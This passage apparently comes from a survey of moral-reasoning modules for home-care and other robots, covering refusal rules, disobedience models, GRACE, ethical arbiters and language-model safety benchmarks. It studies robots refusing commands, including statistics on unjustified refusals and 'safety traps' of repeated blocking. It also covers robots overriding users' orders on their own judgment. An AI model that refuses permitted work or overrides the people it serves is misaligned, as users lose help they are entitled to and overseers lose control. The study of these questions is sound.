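Robot α adopts goal φ if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. Obligations come from people's roles. A supervisor can oblige the robot to adopt ordinary goals, and an administrator can also oblige it to adopt certain reserved ones. In the demonstration, the robot is permitted to leave a goal undone if achieving it might harm anyone, including the robot.

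This rule would make a home-care robot rather inflexible. The robot would not bring the resident's sister a glass of water until someone had given her a role. It would also refuse whenever it was permitted to, because the rule does not let it choose to do a slightly risky errand that it may decline.

In the demonstration, a Nao robot stands at the edge of a surface. When a person tells it to walk forward, it adopts the goal and starts its walking procedure. The procedure switches on the sonar sensors, detects no surface in front and reports a failure, which also adds "no support ahead" to the robot's beliefs. The robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot doesn't adopt the goal, because walking forward now counts as unsafe under its rules, and it tells the person so. The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot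 accepts this, and when it receives the order a third time, it walks.

The promise to catch the robot matters because the rule about falling allows exceptions. Exceptions are useful because people often know things that the robot can't detect. But the published rules don't test whether the person is close enough to catch it. A resident could get round a belief about private letters just as easily by saying "my sister won't mind", so the robot needs a way to check the claim, such as asking the sister.

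Briggs and Scheutz presented this as a proof of concept, with handcrafted explanations for the refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues object that the process ignores the robot's own schedule, but Mirsky credits it with considering competing goals. The 2015 paper lists priority and timing as a condition but gives no rule for weighing a new request against work already under way.

Slavkovik's group propose checking feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency, in that order. They would run these checks only on a trigger, such as a command that interrupts another task, because checking every command would slow the robot down.

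### Keeping to an assigned task

A robot that has accepted an instruction may still abandon it for other worthwhile goals. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues studied this with the simulated rescue vehicle mentioned earlier. The vehicle holds two people, considers a detour only for victims within five cells, and completes a rescue by delivering the person to a safe haven. Five versions of the vehicle, called agents, each ran the same 1,000 randomly generated scenarios under two conditions. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took one unit, like any other move, but still counted as violating a norm.

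The table shows how often each agent completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | Behaviour | Hazards cost no extra time | Hazards cost extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Pursues only the assigned victim and ignores hazards | 100% | 72.6% |
| Utilitarian | Makes any detour that raises its score | 63.3% | Lowest of the five |
| Rule-following | Pursues only the assigned victim and avoids hazards | 81.1% | 81.3% |
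| Combined | Makes detours that raise its score and avoids hazards | 50.7% | About the same |
| Dutiful | As combined, but only if it can still complete the assigned rescue | 81.1% | 81.2% |

When hazards slowed the agents down, the rule-following agent did better than the amoral one. This is weak evidence that moral rules help with a task, because the amoral agent lost time driving through hazards that a better planner would have avoided for practical reasons.

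The other condition shows the rule's drawback more clearly. The amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the rule-following agent failed in nearly a fifth of them. Most of these failures probably occurred because the victims were inside hazard zones, which the rule-following agent never enters. Each scenario has five zones of four by four cells, which together cover about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps. If the program scatters victims at random, about 18% of the assigned victims are inside a zone. Lack of time is unlikely to explain many failures, since the deadline is 45 time units and no two cells are more than 38 moves apart. The rule-following agent was therefore abandoning people to avoid hazards, which its designers could change by ranking the two concerns differently.

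The combined agent's result was worse because of its detours. It decides on them with the utility score described earlier, which for a state *s* of the simulation is

*U*(*s*) = 100*r* + 50*c* − 100*d* − *h* − *t*,

where *r*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of people rescued, aboard and dead, *h* is the exposure to hazards and *t* is the time used.

The agent compares the current state *s* with *s*′, the predicted state just after it has picked up another victim *v*. It makes the detour if *v* is outside the hazard zones and *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*).

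Suppose the vehicle has 24 time units left, the assigned victim is 18 units ahead, and a second victim is 4 units behind. Turning back to collect the second victim gains 50 points for carrying someone and loses 4 for time, a net gain of 46, so the combined agent turns back. It then has 20 units left for a 22-unit journey to the assigned victim, who dies before the vehicle arrives.

The utility test misses this loss because its prediction stops at the pickup. At that moment the assigned victim is still alive, so the score does not yet include the 100-point penalty for a death. The dutiful agent therefore has an extra condition in its acceptance test:

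Allowed(*s*, *v*) ∧ CanStillSucceed(*s*, *v*) ∧ *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*).

"Allowed" means the victim is outside the hazard zones. "CanStillSucceed" means the vehicle could make the detour and still reach the assigned victim in time. Here the detour and the remaining journey would take 26 units but only 24 are left, so the dutiful agent drives on.

Predicting further ahead would not be enough to protect the assigned victim. All the victims have the same deadline, so if the vehicle drives on, the second victim dies instead. Either way, a score calculated after the deadline would include one person saved and one dead. The agent needs a separate reason to prefer the assigned victim, and its commitment to the user provides one. The policy did not reduce the total number of rescues. When hazards caused delays, the dutiful agent rescued more people on average than any of the others.

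A home-care robot could use the same test. If the sister asks for her glasses while the robot is fetching the tablets, it would check whether it can bring the glasses and still deliver the tablets by eight. Its designers would have to write new rules, because those in the study refer to victims and hazard zones. The robot could also ask the resident whether the tablets can wait, whereas the simulated vehicle had no way to consult its user.

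### When the robot is wrong

The main objection to all this is that a robot able to override people may do so wrongly. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the problem into mathematics. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives orders that don't serve it. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders and then takes whichever action the estimate favours. Its advantage over an obedient robot is

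Δ = E[*R*(action the robot takes) − *R*(action she ordered)],

where *R* measures how well an action serves her real preferences and E is the expected value. They prove that with a correct model and the best possible estimate, Δ is never negative. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can improve on the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

The result changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about, because the robot then disobeys too often and may serve her worse than one that follows every order. For example, the resident may want her curtains closed at noon because she has a migraine. If the robot's model covers only daylight and heating bills, closed curtains can never be the best choice, so the robot will open them however often she tells it not to. A model with extra, irrelevant features does much less harm, because it makes the robot more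 obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

A moral-belief module applies written beliefs instead of guessing at people's preferences, but it can still lack the fact that matters. One response is to let the robot refuse instructions only on narrow grounds. Mirsky recommends starting with settings where the robot and the people share the same objectives, defining clearly when the robot may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. A home-care robot, for example, could refuse to harm other people but leave most decisions about the resident's own life to her. Slavkovik's group class a robot's refusal to bring an alcoholic a beer among the refusals that a person could most reasonably reject.

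A robot that refuses less may allow more harm. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compares several policies in a simulation where a robot receives safe and risky commands. A policy of refusing commands above a fixed level of estimated risk made 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified, but 25.8% of the risky commands still led to harm. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reduced that figure to 0.5%, but it made 19.2 refusals per episode, 78% of them justified. Unjustified refusals therefore rose from about one per episode to about four.

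Another safeguard is for the robot to state its reasons. Aha and Coman point out that rebellion usually arises because one side has information that the other lacks. If the robot explains that it wants to open the curtains to save on lighting, the resident can tell it about her migraine. Talking things over also helped the agent in Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation. When they removed its options to ask for clarification and propose alternatives, its F1 score for refusals fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if the agent refuses most of the commands it should refuse and few of the others.

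They also asked 54 people to rate robots in written scenarios, such as one where a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for robots that complied, 6.11 for robots that refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 for robots that refused and offered a safer alternative. All ten requests were clearly risky, so we can learn little from the study about how people react when a robot refuses by mistake.

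People do not always insist when a robot objects. In one experiment described by Briggs and colleagues, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot protested when they chose a red tower they had just seen it finish building, but it would give in after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before then. The robot's only argument for sparing the tower was that it had built it, so people may well leave a mistaken refusal unchallenged even when they can overrule it.

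The wording of a refusal also matters. The same researchers showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two players a board game. While one player is out of the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to look inside the absent player's wallet. The robot replies with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or with a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh a response to the hint request and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild a response to the wallet request. A module that stores severity scores could use them to choose the wording.

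Another way to limit the damage is to let the robot refuse but not act independently. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) analyse a game in which a person proposes each action and an assistant can only obey or block it, and nothing changes if it blocks. Such a robot could decline to open the curtains, but it could not open them against the resident's wishes. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the person's goal exists, the best strategies for both sides lead to that goal. The result assumes that the assistant can always tell which actions are harmful and that the surroundings don't change.

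If there is no safe path, the assistant and the person can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never reaches the goal. A robot guiding the resident to the doctor might refuse to take the icy steps or the steep ramp every morning while she misses her appointments. Their scoring rewards the assistant for each harmful action it blocks, so repeating these refusals would even raise its score. A robot in a home should instead refer the problem to a person, for instance by asking a neighbour to clear the steps. Referral also helps with obligations, which the robot cannot fulfil just by blocking actions. If the resident has fallen, the robot can call someone and let them decide whether to move her.

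Finally, someone has to decide which refusals a user may override. Slavkovik's group would let users override a refusal that protects only the user, although the group also argues that a guide robot should not let its owner walk in front of a car. It would not let users override a refusal that protects other people's physical safety, because those people have not consented to the risk. It would let users override a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds if the users understand the violation and accept liability.

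This would let the resident hear her sister's letter as long as she took the blame. The sister has not consented to that, just as a bystander has not consented to physical danger, so the argument for protecting bystanders should apply to her too. It would be more consistent to let the resident override beliefs that protect only her, and to require the sister's agreement to override beliefs that protect the sister. Emergencies would still need an exception, for example if the resident has collapsed and the letter contains the name of her medicine.

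## Choosing when moral beliefs conflict

Suppose the resident collapses at two in the morning. An ambulance is ten minutes away, and its crew has asked the robot which medicine she started last week. The name is in the letter addressed to her sister, who is out for the night. A neighbour across the landing also knows it.

Whatever the robot does now, it will violate a moral belief. Reading the letter violates the belief about other people's post. Knocking on the neighbour's door breaks three house rules: don't wake people at night, don't leave the flat and don't leave the front door open. Doing nothing violates the obligation to help someone in danger. A module that can only block forbidden actions would leave the robot standing in the hall, the worst of the three options.

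### Ranks, weights, exceptions and telephone calls

A strict ranking orders beliefs by seriousness and compares the options on the most serious beliefs first, using less serious ones only to break ties. A weighted sum gives each belief a weight, adds up the weights of the beliefs that each option breaks, and picks the option with the lowest total. In the table, helping someone in danger is a first-rank belief with a weight of 20, the privacy of letters is second-rank with a weight of 5, and each house rule is third-rank with a weight of 2.

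| Option | Beliefs broken | Strict ranking | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | One first-rank | Worst | 20 |
| Read the letter | One second-rank | Second best | 5 (best) |
| Wake the neighbour | Three third-rank | Best | 6 |

The robot crosses the landing if it uses the ranking and opens the letter if it uses the weights. The methods differ in whether several small wrongs can add up to more than one larger wrong.

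A designer who prefers the ranking's answer can get it from weights, here by raising the weight for letters to 7. If each belief counts at most once per plan, a weighted sum always agrees with a strict ranking as long as each belief weighs more than all the lower-ranked ones together. No weights could guarantee this agreement for the clean towels discussed earlier, because the robot could deliver any number of them.

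Households can rank wrongs more easily than they can weight them, since people only have to say which of two wrongs is worse. But a strict ranking, like the list of forbidden states discussed earlier, doesn't account for how likely each wrong is. A weighted sum can do so by multiplying each wrong's weight by its probability.

With prioritised exceptions, people rank moral beliefs one pair at a time. The household can decide that a medical emergency outranks the privacy of letters without ranking that privacy against an open front door. This is less work than ranking every belief, and each priority is a sentence that residents can read and dispute. However, two beliefs may conflict before anyone has set a priority between them.

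The robot can also refer the choice to a person, which sometimes removes the conflict. If the sister answers her phone and agrees, reading the letter no longer violates her privacy. But she may not answer, so the robot needs a time limit and a fallback rule. With an ambulance ten minutes away, it might try her for two minutes and then go to the neighbour.

### Taking the least unethical plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a strict ranking to choose plans for an unmanned aircraft. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions. An ethical principle E*φ* means that the program treats it as unethical "to allow or cause" *φ* to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of these principles, ordered by how bad it is to violate each one, and principles can tie. Because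 the definition includes "allow", the program can also violate a principle by doing nothing.

The program, called Ethan, treats its ordinary plans as ethical by default. It uses the policy only when it has no plan left or its plans aren't working. It then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might break. Unlike Arkin's governor, which blocks attacks that break a prohibition, Ethan will carry out an unethical plan if every alternative is at least as bad.

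Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the same program, give the rule for comparing plans. In effect, if *n*ᵣ(*p*) is the number of principles of rank *r* that plan *p* might break, then *p* is more ethical than *q* if

*n*ᵣ(*p*) < *n*ᵣ(*q*) at the most serious rank *r* where the two numbers differ.

In one of their examples, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. The planner returns three plans.

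| Landing site | What the plan risks, most serious first |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Hitting people; breaking the low-flying rule |
| Field with power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure; hitting objects on the ground; breaking the low-flying rule; damaging the aircraft |
| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure; breaking the low-flying rule |

Hitting people is the most serious risk, which rules out the first field. The other two sites pose equal risk to infrastructure, but the road is the better choice because it has no risk comparable to the second field's risk of hitting objects on the ground.

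In another example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. It turns left. In the text, the most serious concern has the highest number, but the numbering is reversed in the printed program for this example. Applying the published rule to the printed numbers would send the aircraft straight on. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a family ranking concerns for its robot could easily make the same mistake.

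Small changes to the rule can also change which plan is preferred. In a later set of slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis summarises the rule slightly differently, saying that if the worst violations are equally bad, the plan with fewer violations overall is better. Suppose every plan open to the home-care robot breaks one first-rank belief. One plan also breaks two house rules, and another also involves reading a letter. Under the original rule, breaking the house rules is better, because they rank below the belief about letters. Under the version in the slides, reading the letter is better, because that plan has two violations instead of three.

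Ethan doesn't measure how badly a plan breaks a principle, so glancing at one line of a letter counts the same as reading it all aloud. It also compares only the plans it receives. If the planner leaves out "wait for the ambulance", Ethan cannot select waiting, even if it is the least bad choice. In the aircraft examples, the planners were stand-ins whose options and labels had been written in advance.

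Each phase of flight has its own ranking, and the program assumes that the aircraft is only ever in one phase. In a home, situations can overlap. One ranking might cover emergencies and another night-time, and both would apply to an emergency at two in the morning. If one ranks letters and the other ranks the front door, neither ranks the two against each other. Dennis and colleagues recognised this problem and left it for later work. *Formal Raising* (2026) lets people configure the priorities and gives an explanation when it resolves a conflict, but someone still has to supply the missing comparison.

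### An arbiter between several reasoners

In Ethan, one ranking covers every concern. Dennis and Fisher had proposed a separate reasoner for each concern, such as safety or privacy, with an arbiter to choose between them. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (Cardoso et al., 2022) turned a design of this kind into general-purpose software. Each reasoner suggests an action, the arbiter chooses one, and an execution agent carries it out. Developers can change how the arbiter decides.

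In the first of the two case studies, a simulated robot accompanies a human inspecting a site with radioactive patches. The safety reasoner is meant to keep the robot close enough to give warnings, while the autonomy reasoner is meant to keep it at a distance, especially once the human is "annoyed", which happens after the robot has stayed close for at least four steps in a row. The arbiter multiplies each suggestion's score by a weight for the reasoner that made it, and picks the suggestion with the highest result.

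If an annoyed human approaches a highly radioactive patch while the robot is some way off, the safety reasoner suggests moving closer and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a score of 3. The arbiter multiplies safety scores by 1.2, so moving closer wins by 3.6 to 3. Without the multiplier, the suggestions would tie, and the arbiter would keep whichever it examined first.

Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of several sets of multipliers. Giving autonomy more weight led the human into radiation more often. Giving safety more weight annoyed the human more but did not reduce exposure, because the warnings already scored high enough to be chosen. This is a good argument for testing weights before relying on them, since a seemingly cautious change brought no benefit.

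The second case study is a smart home that detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners each suggest one action and mark it "yes", "maybe" or "no":

| Reasoner, in order of priority | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| Safety | Warn the parents |
| Law | Warn the authorities |
| Privacy | Warn the teenager |
| Reliability | Log the event |

The arbiter forwards every action marked "yes". It uses the order of priority only when there are none, to choose among the actions marked "maybe". In the sample run, the only "yes" came from privacy, so the house warned the teenager.

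If a first offence occurs while the parents are at home, the safety reasoner returns "yes" for telling the parents and the privacy reasoner returns "yes" for telling the teenager. The execution agent takes the first action on the list it receives, so the order of the list determines whether the parents find out. The ranking has no effect when two reasoners return "yes" for different actions, though Cardoso and colleagues point out that a developer could write a more elaborate execution agent.

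### How GRACE settles conflicts

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues published in January 2026, uses prioritised exceptions. At each time step *t*, three modules work in sequence on the latest observation *o*:

Φ = MoralModule(*o*ₜ)
*a*′ = DecisionMakingModule(Φ, *o*ₜ)
*a*ₜ = Guard(*a*′, Φ, *o*ₜ)

The Moral Module works out Φ, the set of permitted types of action. The Decision-Making Module contains the original AI agent, which can have almost any design, and proposes the action *a*′ that best serves the agent's goal within those types. The Guard checks whether *a*′ belongs to a permitted type. If it doesn't, the Guard blocks it and may ask for another proposal or suggest one. The Moral Module can also pass on its reasons, so that the agent doesn't have to discover by trial and error why some actions are not permitted.

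The Moral Module's reasoning follows the philosopher John Horty, who treats moral rules as defaults that hold unless something stronger defeats them. The module stores the kinds of fact that count as reasons, the fill-in-the-blank rules described earlier, and the priorities between rules. If two applicable rules conflict and one has priority, the module sets the weaker rule aside in that case but keeps it stored.

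Jahn and colleagues' imaginary AI therapist starts with two rules:

- Privacy: if data *X* is private, protect *X*.
- Wishes: if the patient expresses wish *X*, follow *X*. This rule has priority over privacy.

A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The privacy rule applies because the patient's location is private, but the other rule doesn't because the patient hasn't expressed a wish. The only permitted type of action is therefore to protect the location. An effective report to the emergency services would disclose it, so the Decision-Making Module does nothing. The Guard finds no breach of privacy and allows the module to do nothing.

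A human adviser sees what happened and objects. GRACE requires an objection to have three parts: what the program did, what it should have done, and why. Here they are "did nothing", "report the risk of harm" and "the harm was foreseeable". The Moral Module first checks which module was at fault. Reporting was not among the permitted types, so the fault lay in its own rules, and it adds another:

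- Harm: if harm *X* is foreseeable, report *X*.

The new rule takes priority over every rule that applied in the criticised case, which here was only the privacy rule. If the same message arrives again, the program may report the danger and disclose the location. The privacy rule still protects the patient's address and medical history at other times.

The patient then sends the message again, this time asking the program not to intervene. Now all three rules apply. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule as before, but it also conflicts with the patient's wish, and neither has priority. The Moral Module permits either reporting the risk or respecting the wish, and in the example the Decision-Making Module chooses to make a call. The Guard then checks the number and could block the call if it isn't an emergency number.

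### Who decides when there is no priority

This last step returns a moral choice to the part of the system that GRACE was built to constrain. In the example, the agent reports the danger because doing so fits its goal of helping patients. An agent whose goal was to keep patients using the service might respect the wish instead, and the Guard would allow this because both options are permitted. Nobody could find the reason for the choice in the rules. Jahn and colleagues make the same complaint about systems trained as one piece.

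One reason for this arrangement is that the Decision-Making Module may be better than symbolic rules at estimating how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether an intervention would work. Those are questions of fact, but how high the risk must be before the program may override the patient's wish is a moral question that a person could answer in advance. The Decision-Making Module could then give its estimate to the Moral Module, which would compare it with the agreed threshold.

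Recording why a priority is missing would also help, because GRACE stores two different cases in the same way. In the first, someone has compared two rules and found either choice acceptable, so the agent can reasonably pick the one that suits its task. In the second, nobody has compared them, as in the therapy example, where the adviser had only seen a message that contained no wish. A household robot could refer the second kind of case to a person and keep a cautious default for when nobody answers.

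Whether a conflict remains open can depend on an incidental detail of an earlier case. If the patient's first message had also included an unrelated request, such as not to talk about family, the wishes rule would have applied in the criticised case. The new harm rule would then have gained priority over the wishes rule too, and the conflict in the second message would already have been settled.

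The adviser can add the missing priority by objecting afterwards, but that might be too late for this patient. Jahn and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the adviser might one day settle disputes between modules over how to interpret the rules. An unresolved priority seems an even better reason to consult the adviser.

GRACE is still mostly a design. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and a full open-source version is in development. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or reduces its performance, how reliably it follows the rules, and whether it can learn from real human advisers.

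### Results from a simulated river

Dargasz (2025) describes the reinforcement-learning approach in detail in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge that a person is also crossing. Another person wanders along the far shore and eventually falls into the water.

The robot has separate neural networks for delivering the parcel, rescuing people and predicting when a move would push somebody off the bridge. It learned its moral rules from an automated judge: rescue people in the water, don't push anyone, and give rescue priority. Dargasz compared it with a robot that learned from a single reward that weighted deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. Each robot made 1,000 runs.

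| Result | Robot with prioritised rules | Robot with weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both robots rescued the person whenever necessary. The robot with prioritised rules made fewer rescues because it had often delivered its parcel before the person fell in. The other robot had learned where the fall would happen, and it went there and waited.

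The 44 pushes match the 44 runs in which the robot detected a conflict between its duties, so it was following its priorities. But the pushes were unnecessary, since the robot with the weighted reward waited one time step for the person on the bridge to move and still reached the water in time.

The two duties therefore conflicted only because the robot took "rescue" to mean "rescue as fast as possible". If the duty had been to reach the person before they drowned, the robot could have fulfilled both. Before prioritising one belief over another, a module should check whether the robot could satisfy both by delaying briefly. In the flat, for instance, a resident might need help that can safely wait until her sister has put on a dressing gown.

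In Dargasz's defence, the judge was not supposed to know how long a person could stay afloat, so rushing was sensible. The other robot had learned the timing over 30,000 training episodes in the same setting, and such training would not be allowed at a real river. Its reward was also hard to set. To guarantee that the highest-reward strategy was also the most ethical, moral results needed a weight of 0.53 if every run began at the usual starting point, but 3.56 if runs could begin anywhere. The higher figure came from a case where the robot was about to deliver its parcel and had to turn back.

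Dargasz then made the outcomes random. Each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person off the bridge, and every run began with the two duties in conflict.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Pushes in 1,000 runs | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

In the last row, the robot pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue. It made the same choice at every setting because its rules don't include probabilities. Dargasz argues that the priority remains sound if the judge cannot know the odds, but accepts that visible signs, such as whether the person is calm or struggling, should matter when they are available. There is no matching figure for a weighted reward because the method for setting the weights doesn't work directly when outcomes are random.

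Both robots also put moral duties strictly before their task. In another test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route would have let the robot deliver its parcel on the way. Both robots took the shortest route to the person. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been permissible. A household would surely agree in similar cases, such as when the robot could put down a tray of hot soup before picking up a dropped blanket.

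Separating the moral rules from the task caused one complete failure. The robot had learned to deliver by the shorter of two bridges, which a person permanently blocked. Once Dargasz switched on the protection against pushing, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After retraining with the protection on, it used the other bridge and delivered in all 1,000. GRACE's Decision-Making Module would likewise need to take the moral rules into account when planning.

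The judge and the robot also applied the rules differently. The judge required the robot to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever fell in first. The robot had learned only to avoid pushing someone, and it rescued the nearest person first. The judge kept objecting, but its feedback could only add or reorder the robot's reasons. Those were already correct, so the robot ignored the feedback. In theory, GRACE addresses this by identifying which module made the mistake and sending the objection there.

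### When people are unsure which moral view is right

All these methods need someone to decide the ranks, weights or priorities, and people may be unsure which moral theory should guide them. One response is to give the robot several theories and weigh them by how credible each one is. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) expresses this as a reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

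*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σ *C*ᵢ *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

*C*ᵢ is the credence, or degree of confidence, that theory *i* is correct, and *W*ᵢ is how good the action is according to that theory. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program can then learn to maximise the total.

To return to the letter, the household might have 70% confidence in a theory that judges actions by their results and 30% in one that judges them by rules. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

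| Option | Results theory | Rules theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter | −1 | −10 | −3.7 |
| Wake the neighbour | −3 | −2 | −2.7 |

The robot wakes the neighbour. The household has more confidence in the results theory, under which reading the letter is better, but reading it is wrong enough under the rules theory to change the outcome.

The two columns may not use the same unit. Multiplying every score in the results column by ten doesn't change that theory, because waking the neighbour is still three times as bad as reading the letter. But the totals become −10 for the letter and −21.6 for the neighbour, so the robot now reads the letter. The method therefore needs a common scale, and the 2020 paper expresses doubt that one exists for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology. The multipliers in Cardoso and colleagues' arbiter depend on a similar assumption,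 that a 3 for safety means as much as a 3 for autonomy.

Following the philosopher William MacAskill, the paper suggests first merging the theories that share a scale, then handling the rest separately. The remaining theories could vote, each with as many votes as its credence. This avoids comparing scores, but with only two theories the more credible one always wins. The rules theory would have no influence on the robot, however serious its objection to opening the letter.

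## Language models as the source of moral judgement in robots

In the designs described so far, people supply the moral beliefs as rules, scores or judged cases, and the software applies them by matching and counting. Large language models offer another source. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which includes so much about privacy, embarrassment and danger that a developer can give a model one general sentence about privacy and expect it to cover the case of the sister in the bath.

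Language models have also changed the host controller. Sandewall's robot stores the name and expected effects of every action, and a moral-belief module can look up both. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which stores neither. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists the inputs of one such model as text, images and numerical readings of the robot's own body. The model's output is "robot actions as numerical values". When such a robot opens the bathroom door, its controller produces a stream of numbers for the arm, none of them labelled "open" or "bathroom".

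### What a module can inspect

Some robots still plan in words at a higher level. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a pair of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, plans the steps of a task, and a VLA turns each step into movement. Developers set up the VLA as a tool that the planning model can call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). A module could therefore check each call, such as "take the towel to the bathroom", before the VLA moves the robot, although the call doesn't specify details such as whether the robot will knock on the door.

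This leaves a module with up to four things to check.

| Material | A problem it can reveal | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The resident asks to hear her sister's letter | The bathroom is occupied |
| Camera image | Someone is in the bath | The video call is still running |
| Written plan | The video call starts before the towel delivery | The robot opens the door without knocking |
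| Predicted motion | The opening door will hit someone | The resident's sister would mind |

The instruction and a picture of the scene are often enough to judge whether a task is safe. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device, which a filter can reject whatever controller the robot has. In other scenes, safety depends on how the robot carries out the instruction. For these, the researchers edit pictures of a scene to add a hazard and use a video-generating model to predict what the robot would do there. The consequence engine uses the same method, but with a physics simulator instead of generated video. The researchers used their version to test controllers, but a moral-belief module could use it before each action if the video model were fast enough.

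Checking the result afterwards isn't enough either. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that a VLA can complete its task while pressing too hard, disturbing nearby objects or nearly dropping what it holds. Under an ordinary success score, a robot that delivers the towel to the bathroom gets full marks even if it shoved the resident on the way.

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language that a language model applies to the robot's situation. Google DeepMind used one in *AutoRT* (2024), a system that directs many robots at once to collect training data. A model uses camera images to propose tasks for each robot. AutoRT includes the constitution in the instructions for proposing tasks and also uses it to criticise the proposals. This resembles Sandewall's check on goals, except that a language model decides whether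 a proposed task conflicts with a rule.

People first wrote such rules by hand, which usually leaves gaps. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated them automatically, starting from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They used text and image generators to produce many more situations in which a robot might do harm. For instance, a report about a child who swallowed a grandparent's tablets could lead to the rule "do not leave medicine where a child can reach it".

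A rule that comes from one accident is likely to be too broad. "Never hand anyone a sharp object" would stop the robot from passing the resident her scissors, handles first. Sermanet's group therefore added a process that automatically amends the rules to make them more nuanced. They also compared constitutions of different lengths, because a short general one leaves more to the model's interpretation and a long specific one may not fit a new situation.

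The ASIMOV benchmark, built to measure the results, contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. A model's score is the share of its verdicts that match people's views of what is desirable and safe. The best score with generated constitutions was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. People would still dispute roughly one verdict in six, though the benchmark draws on accidents and contains far more difficult cases than a robot would meet in an ordinary day.

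A household can easily read a constitution, but it tells them less about how the robot will act than they might expect. Arkin's records contain a logical form that a person can compare with the description. A constitution contains only sentences, which the language model interprets in each situation, and a new version of the model may interpret the same sentence differently.

### Recognising danger and judging actions

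*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the benchmark with a smaller and more demanding one, ASIMOV-2.0. The scenarios are based on injury reports from a system that covers about 100 US hospitals. One model turned each report into a short scenario and a possible robot action, a second model criticised the draft, and the first revised it. Five people then answered the test questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped the scenarios on which they disagreed too much.

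In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her at once. The model under test has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how telling her would affect the danger and how severe the injury would be afterwards.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model respects the robot's physical limits. The model receives a picture and a statement such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and has to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. It fails if it points to any object that exceeds the limit.

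| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge from text whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct for the best models |
| Respect the robot's physical limits when pointing | Limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

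The models date from September 2025 and their successors are much stronger, so the differences between the tasks matter more than the scores. The models were considerably better at naming a danger than at judging what an action would do about it, and a moral-belief module mostly has to do the latter. Two of the three leading models scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower with videos than with text. Smaller models, which are the most likely to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower. All models improved when given more computing time to reason before answering.

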